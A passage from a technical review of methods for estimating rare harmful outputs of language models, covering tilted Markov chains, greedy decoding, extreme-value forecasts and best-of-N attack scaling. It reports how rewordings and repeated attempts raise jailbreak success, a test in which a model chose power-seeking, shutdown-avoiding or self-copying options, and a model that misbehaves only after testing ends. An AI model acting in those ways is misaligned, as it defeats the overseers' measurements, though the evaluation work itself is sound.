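No model can write directly from the tilted distribution, because the score depends on the whole answer. Dorman and colleagues reach it with a Markov chain, using a technique that physicists call transition path sampling. The chain starts with a normal answer from the model. At each step, it cuts the answer at a random position, keeps the text before the cut and lets the model write a new ending. It accepts the new version with probability

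$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\lambda\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

and otherwise keeps the old version and counts it again. A higher score always wins, while a lower one sometimes does. After enough steps, the chain visits answers in proportion to their tilted probabilities. The rule contains no token probabilities because the model itself writes the new endings, so those probabilities cancel. (If answers differ in length, the rule needs a small correction.)

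### Joining several tilts into one estimate

An answer from the tilted distribution has an importance weight of $Z(\lambda)e^{-\lambda s(y)}$, but $Z(\lambda)$ is unknown. It is the average of $e^{\lambda s(y)}$ over the deployed model's answers, and for a strong tilt that average depends almost entirely on answers too rare to sample directly. The way out is to use several tilts of increasing strength, because the ratio between neighbouring values of $Z$ is an ordinary average that the weaker tilt can supply:

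$$\frac{Z(\lambda_{k+1})}{Z(\lambda_k)} = \mathbb{E}_{\lambda_k}\!\left[e^{(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k)\,s(y)}\right]$$

With no tilt, $Z$ is 1, so multiplying the ratios gives $Z$ at each of the other tilts. The splitting identity also computes one extreme number by multiplying several moderate ones.

Dorman and colleagues use a more efficient version that pools the samples from all the tilts. If a share $\alpha_k$ of the samples comes from tilt $k$, each answer gets the weight

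$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{\lambda_k s(y)}/Z(\lambda_k)}$$

When the tester computes the values of $Z$ from the weighted samples, the results must match the values they started with, which gives one equation per tilt. A program solves these equations together. The estimated probability is then the average of the weights, with answers outside the event counted as zero. Neighbouring tilts have to produce some of the same scores, or the equations can't connect them. Dorman and colleagues treat an overlap of 3% as the minimum.

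### Results on a model of children's stories

The researchers tested their method on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller relative of the model above, by having it write 100-token continuations of a story about a rhinoceros. One score was a standard readability index that rises with the length of words and sentences, so the rare event was a children's story that is very hard to read. The researchers ran the chains through ten tilts of increasing strength in each direction, with 40,000 steps per tilt. They discarded the first tenth of each run, and all samples from any tilt where parallel chains still gave different results.

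With about the same number of generated tokens, the chains produced samples at the far ends of the distribution, where direct sampling produced none. According to the ICML summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study completions with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

No direct count can confirm a number that small. Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from only half the steps, and some estimates at the extremes changed by nearly their own size. They think those estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. The comparison tests whether the chains have settled, but it would miss a type of answer that none of them reached.

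One of the hard-to-read stories was about a character named "Trurururu", with the syllable "ru" then repeated dozens of times. The index treats such a string as an extremely long word, so the tilt favoured text that the index mis-scores. A tilt towards a harm judge's score could just as easily favour text that the judge misreads.

### Obstacles to using it for harm

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't work as the score. Until the chain finds a harmful answer, every version scores zero and the chain accepts every change, so it searches no better than direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues suggest a graded substitute, such as the number of words that often occur in unsafe text. The final estimate can still use the real verdict, as long as the substitute leads the chain to the answers that the verdict counts as harmful.

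Strong tilts can also trap a chain at an extreme answer, because almost every new ending scores lower and the chain rejects nearly all of them. The researchers capped the readability score at 15 partly for this reason.

Refusals add another difficulty, because the first few tokens often decide whether a model complies. A random cut in a 100-token answer rarely falls that early, and when it does, the chain discards almost everything that made the answer score well. The algorithm as printed also never changes the first token of the answer. This hardly matters after a prompt that ends in "rhinoc", where the model is almost certain to continue with "eros", but a chain that started with "I" could never reach an answer that starts with "Sure". A tester would have to allow cuts before the first token and start many chains.

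A large company has enough compute to run these chains. The chains for one score generated about 400 million tokens. Google reported processing on the order of $10^{15}$ tokens a month in 2025, so this is about one second of its traffic. For 1,000 prompts with answers ten times as long, the same number of steps would take about three hours of that traffic, though longer answers would probably need more steps. The readability index takes almost no compute, but a harm judge would have to read about 8 million answers for every prompt.

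### Why a tilt isn't a temperature

Dorman and colleagues' second score was the log-probability of the answer. With $s(y) = \log p(y)$, the tilted distribution becomes

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1+\lambda}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

which is sequence-level tempering with $T = 1/(1+\lambda)$. Raising the temperature is therefore a tilt too, but one that favours improbable answers of every kind. Unusual refusals and gibberish gain along with harmful answers.

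A tilt towards harm also preserves the relative probabilities of equally harmful answers. If one is 1,000 times as likely as another under the deployed model, it stays 1,000 times as likely under the tilt, while sequence-level tempering at $T = 2$ reduces the ratio to about 32. Tilted samples therefore show which harmful answers users would get, whereas tempered samples over-represent unlikely ones.

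In both splitting and the biased Markov chains, the model generates text with its deployed temperature and truncation rule, so the estimate applies only to those settings. To compare two temperatures, a tester has to run the whole procedure once at each.

### What each estimator needs

Every method in the table also needs a judge, whose errors affect the estimate. The splitting and chain methods require a model that will continue a partial answer, which some commercial chat services don't allow.

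| Method | Access | Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Outputs only | The event is common enough to appear | Finds nothing and gives only an upper bound |
| Importance sampling with a less safe variant | Weights and token scores | The variant fails in the same ways as the deployed model | Misses a type of failure without any warning |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by the judge's score | Outputs, continuing from partial answers | Partial answers show signs of coming harm | Harm depends on one rare token or comes from a group that looked safe |
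| Weighted ensemble, grouped by hidden states | The same, plus hidden states | Similar hidden states mean similar risk | The same, and a poor grouping can do worse than counting |
| Tilted Markov chains | Outputs, continuing from partial answers | A graded score rises steadily towards the event | Chains get stuck, tilts don't overlap, or the score has a loophole |

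## Rare failures that remain at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes chance from the answer but leaves it in the prompt, because nobody controls what users send. Each prompt's harm probability is then either 0 or 1, and the deployment rate reduces to

$$p = \sum_{c \in F} D(c)$$

where $F$ is the set of prompts whose greedy answer is harmful and $D(c)$ is again each prompt's share of traffic. (The greedy answer isn't always the most likely complete answer, because the software takes the best token at each step without considering what follows.)

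*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines a model's failure probability relative to the distribution of tasks it is given in practice. The same model at temperature zero can therefore fail at different rates in a homework app and a coding tool.

### Failures that repeat

At temperature zero, a prompt in $F$ produces the same harmful answer every time, whether a user presses "regenerate" or someone else sends the same words.

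This changes the pattern of failures even if the average stays the same. Suppose a service handles 2.5 billion messages a day with a deployment rate of one in a billion. If failures are independent, there are 2.5 harmful answers a day on average, and 92% of days have at least one. Now suppose the service uses greedy decoding and receives each prompt 1,000 times a day. There are then only 2.5 million different prompts a day, so the chance that any of them fails on a given day is about 0.25%. The average is still 2.5 harmful answers a day, but they come 1,000 at a time, on roughly one day a year.

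Greedy decoding also changes what an attacker has to do. If a model samples its answers and a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Under greedy decoding, resending the prompt gives the same answer, so the attacker has to reword it instead. If 1 in 10,000 rewordings has a harmful greedy answer, 10,000 random rewordings have the same 63% chance of including one, and anyone who copies that wording will get the harmful answer every time.

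Real services are less regular than this, as the changed verdicts at temperature zero showed. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Engineers can prevent this, but doing so usually slows the service.

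### The dispute over deterministic testing

*Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) argues that testing a model only with greedy decoding makes it look safer than it is. If the greedy answer to a prompt is harmless, the test records no risk, however probable the harmful alternatives are. Joshi and colleagues use the term "hidden tail mass" for the probability of harm that such a test misses. If a prompt has a harmless greedy answer but a 1% chance of a harmful answer per sample, a user who draws 16 samples has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

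The argument is sound when the developer tests with greedy decoding and the service samples. It is much weaker when the service also uses greedy decoding, because the hidden answers hardly ever reach a user. Greedy testing can also overstate the risk of sampling. In the earlier traffic example with 1,000 vulnerable prompts, greedy decoding produced 1,000 harmful answers and sampling at $T = 1$ produced 910. The hidden tail mass does not capture this overstatement, because it includes only prompts whose greedy answer is harmless.

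Testers can learn from sampling even when the service itself uses greedy decoding. If a model has a 45% chance of complying with one prompt and a one-in-a-billion chance of complying with another, both prompts pass a greedy test, but a small change in wording is probably much more likely to make the first one fail.

Joshi and colleagues also claim that greedy tests mislead more as models become more capable. This empirical claim needs more caution than the logical argument. The paper's table on reasoning shows a similar trend, but the values are labelled "simulated" in its caption.

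An objection to the paper is that a deterministic failure is easier to reproduce and patch. A developer can rerun the prompt, see the failure, change the model or add a filter, and confirm with one more run that the prompt no longer fails. When outputs are sampled randomly and a failure occurs once in 10,000 samples, the developer needs about 30,000 clean samples, by the rule of three, to show that a patch has reduced the failure rate. Joshi and colleagues agree that determinism is valuable for debugging, some audits and regression tests, which check that an update hasn't brought back old faults, but they point out that it also makes exploits reproducible.

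Fixing a model's failure on one prompt doesn't necessarily fix it on rewordings of that prompt. A developer who has fixed every known failure still doesn't know what share of traffic triggers the unknown ones.

### Searching for inputs that fail

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a random input makes a model choose a particular token as its greedy next token, when this rarely happens. The study used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and eight exactly specified input distributions. One consisted of random hexadecimal characters, and another of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. The tokens in each input were independent, so the probability of an input was the product of its tokens' probabilities.

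To get reference values, the researchers ran the models on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and gave each estimation method a budget of $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) model calls. With that budget, a target token with a probability of $10^{-7}$ has only a 0.7% chance of appearing even once in direct sampling.

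Two of the methods use importance sampling, drawing inputs that favour the target token and correcting for this with importance weights. The first treats each position separately. It measures how much each possible input token raises the target's score on average, and makes the helpful ones more common. The second runs a Markov chain that replaces one input token at a time and visits inputs more often if they give the target a high score. It can find tokens that only matter in combination, such as two identical tokens at the end of the input.

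The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before its output, and don't need to find any failing input. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on ordinary inputs, fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate how often the target would score highest. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

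Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, while fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the position-by-position search worked better on the smaller models and the Markov chain method worked better on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising, because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the rare output. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy, because hashes behave like random numbers. A model that misbehaved only when it found evidence that testing was over could cause the same difficulty.

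### What proper scoring changes

This ranking depended on a correction that a real tester couldn't make. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat q$ of a true probability $q$ by

$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Many estimates were zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's results with a fitted curve. Fitting the curve required the true probabilities.

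Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed that step in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July. Their score gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and the user can set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced a method that applies splitting to activations. It fits a distribution to the real activations, draws 2,000 artificial ones, and repeatedly copies and varies those that come closest to producing the target token.

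The next table gives the average scores for the four-layer model. Lower is better, and scores are only comparable within a column.

| Method | Both kinds of error count about equally | Underestimates count more |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 28 | 4,500 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 47 | 860 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 380 | 280,000 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 710 | 540,000 |

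Importance sampling drops from first place to last. For the rarest tokens, its search often found no input that produced the token, so it estimated a probability of zero, which would be dangerous in a safety report. How far it falls behind the other methods depends on the penalty chosen for zero estimates, and a mild enough penalty can change its rank.

The choice between the other two methods depends on which error would do more harm. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. Overestimating is the safer error when the failure would be catastrophic. Splitting on activations is less biased, but it needs 300 to 400 times as much computing time, and its estimates are sometimes far too low. On hexadecimal text, 1 of its 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low. That rose to 11 of 12 when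 the researchers replaced the fitted distribution with a bell curve, which makes extreme activations rarer.

The reference values are uncertain for the rarest events. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four events, which gives a standard error of 48%. Once Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the fewest events, their method no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition when both errors counted equally, though it kept its advantage among the rarest of the remaining tokens.

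These results don't measure harm. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about a single token could simply filter it out. Neither study tested a model with more than four layers.

### Failures with a common ingredient

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used larger models and more natural prompts. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The prompts were mathematics word problems built from templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers.

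The models answered each problem several times at their recommended settings, not at temperature zero, and the most common answer counted as the final one. Like greedy decoding, such a vote removes much of the randomness from the final answer. If all wrong attempts give the same answer and ties count as failures, a vote among 16 attempts lowers a 10% error rate to 0.006% and raises a 60% error rate to 86%.

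The failures that remained after the vote were concentrated on a few values. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when a sugar-to-water ratio ended in 1. In those cases, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason.

This supports patching, since correcting errors on a few values could remove most of the failures. Kim and colleagues suggest extra training or safeguards aimed at those values. If harmful answers cluster in the same way, a developer wouldn't have to find every failing prompt individually, but arithmetic errors are only weak evidence that they do.

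Clustering also makes the failure rate easier to estimate. The researchers used the cross-entropy method to learn which values to sample more often, then corrected for the uneven sampling with importance weights. The best case was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where they needed 156 times fewer problems than with uniform sampling. Across the 17 combinations of model and template, with the largest votes and the same setting, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold.

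The saving in the best case also depended heavily on removing chance from the answer. It was a factor of 1.1 with votes among 4 attempts, 2.8 with 8 and 156 with 16. The approach should therefore suit greedy decoding, but it needs a template with a known list of values, which ordinary user messages don't have.

### Prompts built from another model's word vectors

Eshra and colleagues avoid templates by constructing a distribution that covers arbitrary strings of tokens. Their method, RareTrap (September 2026), works as follows:

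1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, where each token has its own position.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token and join the tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the model under test and measure its answer.

RareTrap then applies subset simulation, the form of splitting that engineers use, to the prompts. At each stage, it keeps the 10% of prompts with the most extreme answers and makes small random changes to their 200 numbers. A full first stage takes 1,000 prompts, and each later stage takes 900 more. The tester only needs to see the tested model's outputs, so the method also works on commercial models.

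The main behaviour was excessive length, meaning an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. Length suits splitting because it rises gradually. The researchers tested ten open models with greedy decoding, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default sampling. For the two commercial models, the estimates therefore include chance in the answer as well as in the prompt. The table shows some of the results:

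| Model | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's vectors | Prompts built from the model's own vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.03% | not tested |

For Nemotron, changing the source of the prompts changed the estimate by a factor of almost 60. Qwen3-14B's rate with Qwen3-0.6B's vectors also varied with prompt length, falling from 1% for 20-token prompts to 0.09% for 80-token prompts.

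Eshra and colleagues warn that these figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The prompts are unreadable strings of characters from several scripts, which hardly any user would send. It would therefore be wrong to multiply GPT-5.4's 1.3% by 2.5 billion daily messages and conclude that users get 33 million runaway answers a day. The method can still compare models on the same artificial prompts.

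Some of the open models' failures may come from temperature zero itself, since greedy decoding is prone to repetition. In one answer, a DeepSeek model wrote "I'm confused" and then that it needed to stop, but it continued for more than 18,000 tokens until it reached the token limit. Running the same prompts at $T = 1$ would show whether sampling breaks such loops. GPT-5.4 also reached the limit in some answers, with sampling on. In nearly all of those cases, it used the whole token budget on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

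Most of these events are common enough to estimate without splitting. The estimate for GPT-5.4 took 1,900 prompts, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced about 25 runaway answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3,700 independent prompts would have produced only about one runaway answer, so splitting was more useful there. The researchers checked RareTrap against direct sampling in only four cases, and they don't claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

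To estimate a deployment rate, a tester would need a distribution of inputs that resembles real traffic. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from another generative model. A model trained on users' messages could both write realistic prompts and calculate their probabilities, which importance sampling requires. The estimate would depend on whether that model gives the right probability to the unusual prompts that cause failures, and a tester can't use traffic logs to confirm this for a prompt that arrives once in a billion messages.

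## Forecasting risk over many prompts and repeated attempts

A tester can estimate how likely each of 1,000 prompts is to produce a harmful output, but deployment brings millions of other prompts, and some of them will be riskier than any in the test. If the highest probabilities in the test follow a regular pattern, the tester can extend that pattern to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a million will be without finding that prompt.

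### The largest of many draws

Such forecasts rely on extreme value statistics, which describes how the largest value in a sample changes as the sample grows. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

If one draw stays at or below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, then $n$ independent draws all do so with probability $F(x)^n$. As $n$ grows, the largest draw tends to rise. A classical theorem concerns its distribution after suitable shifting and rescaling. If that distribution settles into a fixed shape, the shape must be one of three:

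| Limiting shape | Typical source | Example | Level exceeded by 1 draw in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | The tail falls roughly exponentially | Chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Fréchet | The tail falls as a power | Chance of exceeding x is x⁻² | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Weibull | The values have a ceiling | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

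In the Gumbel example, every tenfold increase in the number of draws $n$ adds 2.3 to the one-in-$n$ level. In the Fréchet example it multiplies the level by about 3.2, and in the Weibull example it cuts the level's distance from the ceiling to a tenth. The largest of $n$ draws exceeds the one-in-$n$ level about 63% of the time, so that level is a reasonable forecast of the maximum.

### A line through the ten highest scores

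The method that Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025 assumes the Gumbel shape. Harm probabilities have a ceiling of 1, so the method first converts each harm probability $q$ into a score without one:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in 1,000 has −1.9, and 50% has 0.4.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that for high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, with a negative slope $a$. If one prompt in $n$ scores above $\psi_n$, then $S(\psi_n) = 1/n$, so

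$$-\ln n = a\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The last step in Anthropic's paper has $\ln n - b$, which doesn't follow from the equation before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), who tested the method independently in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use a plus sign there.

The tester ranks the prompts by score and takes the top ten. With 1,000 prompts, the highest score gets an estimated $S$ of 1/1,001, the second 2/1,001, and so on. The tester then estimates $a$ and $b$ by ordinary least squares.

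Two points are enough for an example. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a harm probability of $10^{-4}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. Their values of $-\ln q$ are 9.21 and 6.91, a ratio of 0.75. A straight line in the scores means that every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln q$ by 0.75 again:

| Number of prompts | −ln q | Forecast for the worst prompt |
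|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 29% |

Extending the tenfold rise in the first two rows would have given 100% for the worst prompt in a million. With the sign printed in the paper, the formula would give 99%. The wrong sign is probably a misprint, because forecasts made with it would have failed the paper's own tests.

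The same line gives the share of prompts above a chosen harm probability. In the example, $-\ln q$ reaches 0.69, or a 50% probability of harm, at about 100 billion prompts. A service with 2.5 billion messages a day would receive such a prompt roughly every 40 days.

A third forecast is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is answered once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt has a high harm probability. Among a million prompts in the example, the worst has a harm probability of only 0.05, but about 1,000 have at least $10^{-3}$ and another 9,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. These roughly 10,000 prompts produce at least 1.9 harmful answers on average, so the chance of at least one is 85% or more.

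The case for a straight line rests partly on an analogy with training. As a model is trained for longer, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text falls as a power of the training effort. Anthropic's researchers suggest that searching through more prompts for a harmful answer is also a form of optimisation and might follow the same rule.

They also argue that the line follows whenever the maximum tends towards the Gumbel shape, but this claim is too strong. The maximum of draws from a normal distribution tends towards that shape, yet the normal tail curves. One draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through these points predicts that one in a million exceeds 5.4, but the true level is 4.75. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the method works only if the tail stays nearly straight up to the size of the deployment.

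### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit information about making or using it. The researchers computed how likely four models were to answer with one fixed sentence that contained such information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

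| | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst prompt, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the worst prompt that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful answer, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Average error for the share of prompts above a threshold, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The last row uses the probability of a single key word in the sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence rarely crossed a threshold.

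The line's forecasts for the worst prompt had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, but 72% of them were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Nearly all the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in percentage points. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

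A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real answers by sampling at least 100 from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the share containing it for the worst prompt in deployment were typically off by a factor of 1.5, while assuming that this share would be no higher than the worst in the test was off by a factor of 3. When no test prompt reached 50% but a later one did, the forecast exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

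The method also worked on prompts that weren't attacks. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for jobs such as sales or medical advice. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For the system prompt most likely to produce the bad choice, the method's forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on a normal distribution. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method's advantage was smaller in the cases where a warning would be most useful.

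The forecasts can also help a tester on a fixed budget decide whether to search for failures with many prompts from a cheap model or a few from an expensive one. They correctly predicted which option would find the riskier prompt in 63% of cases, and in 79% of cases where the two results differed by a factor of more than 100.

### Where the line can go wrong

The line is fitted to only ten points, so its slope is uncertain. In the worked example, the worst prompt in a million has a predicted harm probability of 5%, but this would be 11% if $-\ln q$ fell 30% faster than the fitted line and 2% if it fell 30% slower. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest adding uncertainty estimates. Using more points would reduce the noise but would include prompts further from the extreme, where the line may have a different slope.

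Schwarzer and Niekum show that noise in a ten-point fit tends to make forecasts too high. The highest score in a small test is usually further out in the tail than its rank suggests, which makes the fitted line too steep. This may be why only a third of Anthropic's main forecasts were too low.

A more dangerous error comes from a kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, and the line from the example would then forecast a harm probability of 5% for the worst prompt in a million. But a million prompts would include about 100 with a harm probability of 50%, and the tested prompts' scores would give no sign of them.

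Real prompts seem to behave this way. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. Anthropic generated all its attack prompts for each substance by giving one model the same instructions, so those prompts were probably much more alike than messages from real users.

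Users also change, but Anthropic's method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers hope that past traffic or a small beta test will be representative enough, and they suggest updating the forecast during deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum took test prompts from only the mildest of four attack families and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error more than quadrupled.

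Risk from attackers who learn from each refusal is even harder to forecast, because they deliberately change the distribution of prompts. Anthropic's experiments cover only attackers who don't adapt, and the researchers leave adaptive ones to future work. They argue that the obvious alternative, actively searching for dangerous prompts, can also go wrong, because it can find prompts that nobody would send and miss dangerous ones by searching in the wrong place.

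Another objection is that the probability of one fixed sentence, though easy to compute, is an incomplete measure of harm because it misses the same information in any other wording. Anthropic addressed this with the experiment on sampled answers, although a key word is still only a proxy for harm. The researchers also suggested importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later used to estimate the probability that a judge would call an answer harmful.

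Finally, the deployments in these tests were at most about 1,000 times as large as the evaluations. Anthropic's researchers argue that reaching billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 prompts to 2.5 billion is a factor of 2.5 million, and each additional factor of ten is another chance for the trend in the tail to change or for a new kind of prompt to appear.

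Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast fits it better. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the difference between the forecast and the result. With a small model that had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. A version that barely changed the model cut the error on toxic WildChat messages by a factor of 3.2.

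Such training could teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score is based only on the first token of the answer, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later in the answer. But in a check on 8,064 longer answers, a 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times before training and never afterwards.

### The same request in other words

A forecast over prompts also has to allow for the many ways of asking for the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another company's model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. It wasn't asked to make them more persuasive. The harm probability often changed by several powers of ten:

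| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| The same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| The same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| The same | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so the researchers checked the rewordings by direct sampling. They drew 100 answers per prompt for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their riskiest rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

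Some rewordings also changed the request. In one original prompt, a user wants to dispute a credit card charge to "trick" a shop into a refund, but the rewording omits the trick and asks how to proceed legally. Such changes could explain part of the shift, although the researchers found the rewordings generally equivalent.

A low harm probability for one wording therefore says little about the next user who wants the same thing. Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen prompts from the whole collection of estimates. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts has a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

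$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of the test prompts have a harm probability above 10%, the chance that 100 new prompts include at least one like this is 63%. The researchers estimated $F$ from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the risk in the other 70%. The predictions matched the observed risk well at several thresholds.

Unlike Anthropic's method, this one doesn't extrapolate, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. But it also assigns zero chance to seeing a prompt with a higher harm probability than any in the test set, however many prompts arrive. The random split also made the task easier. With 25 rewordings per request, almost every request in the deployment set had some rewordings in the test set. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but not how well it works for new requests.

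### Many tries at one request

If a single prompt has probability $q$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance that $N$ answers are all harmless falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-qN}$. At $q = 1\%$, that chance is 37% after 100 tries and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

Over a mixed set of requests, the share that has produced no harmful answer falls much more slowly, because the easy requests fail early and leave the hard ones behind. After $N$ tries, most of the survivors have harm probabilities below roughly $1/N$. If the density of harm probabilities near zero is $C q^{b-1}$, the surviving share is approximately

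$$\int_0^\infty e^{-qN}\, C q^{b-1}\, dq = C\,\Gamma(b)\, N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The integral follows from substituting $z = qN$. With $b = 0.3$, every tenfold increase in tries halves the surviving share.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the number of tries implies a power law near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link for models that make repeated attempts at a set of problems.

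Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on data from attacks on several models with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each request alone, the gap between the probability of success and 100% closed exponentially as attempts increased. Averaged over all the requests, the gap followed a power law for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, but it closed faster than any power law for Llama 3 8B. Every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

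### The Beta law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the success probability per try varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}$. The expected share of requests that survive $N$ tries is then

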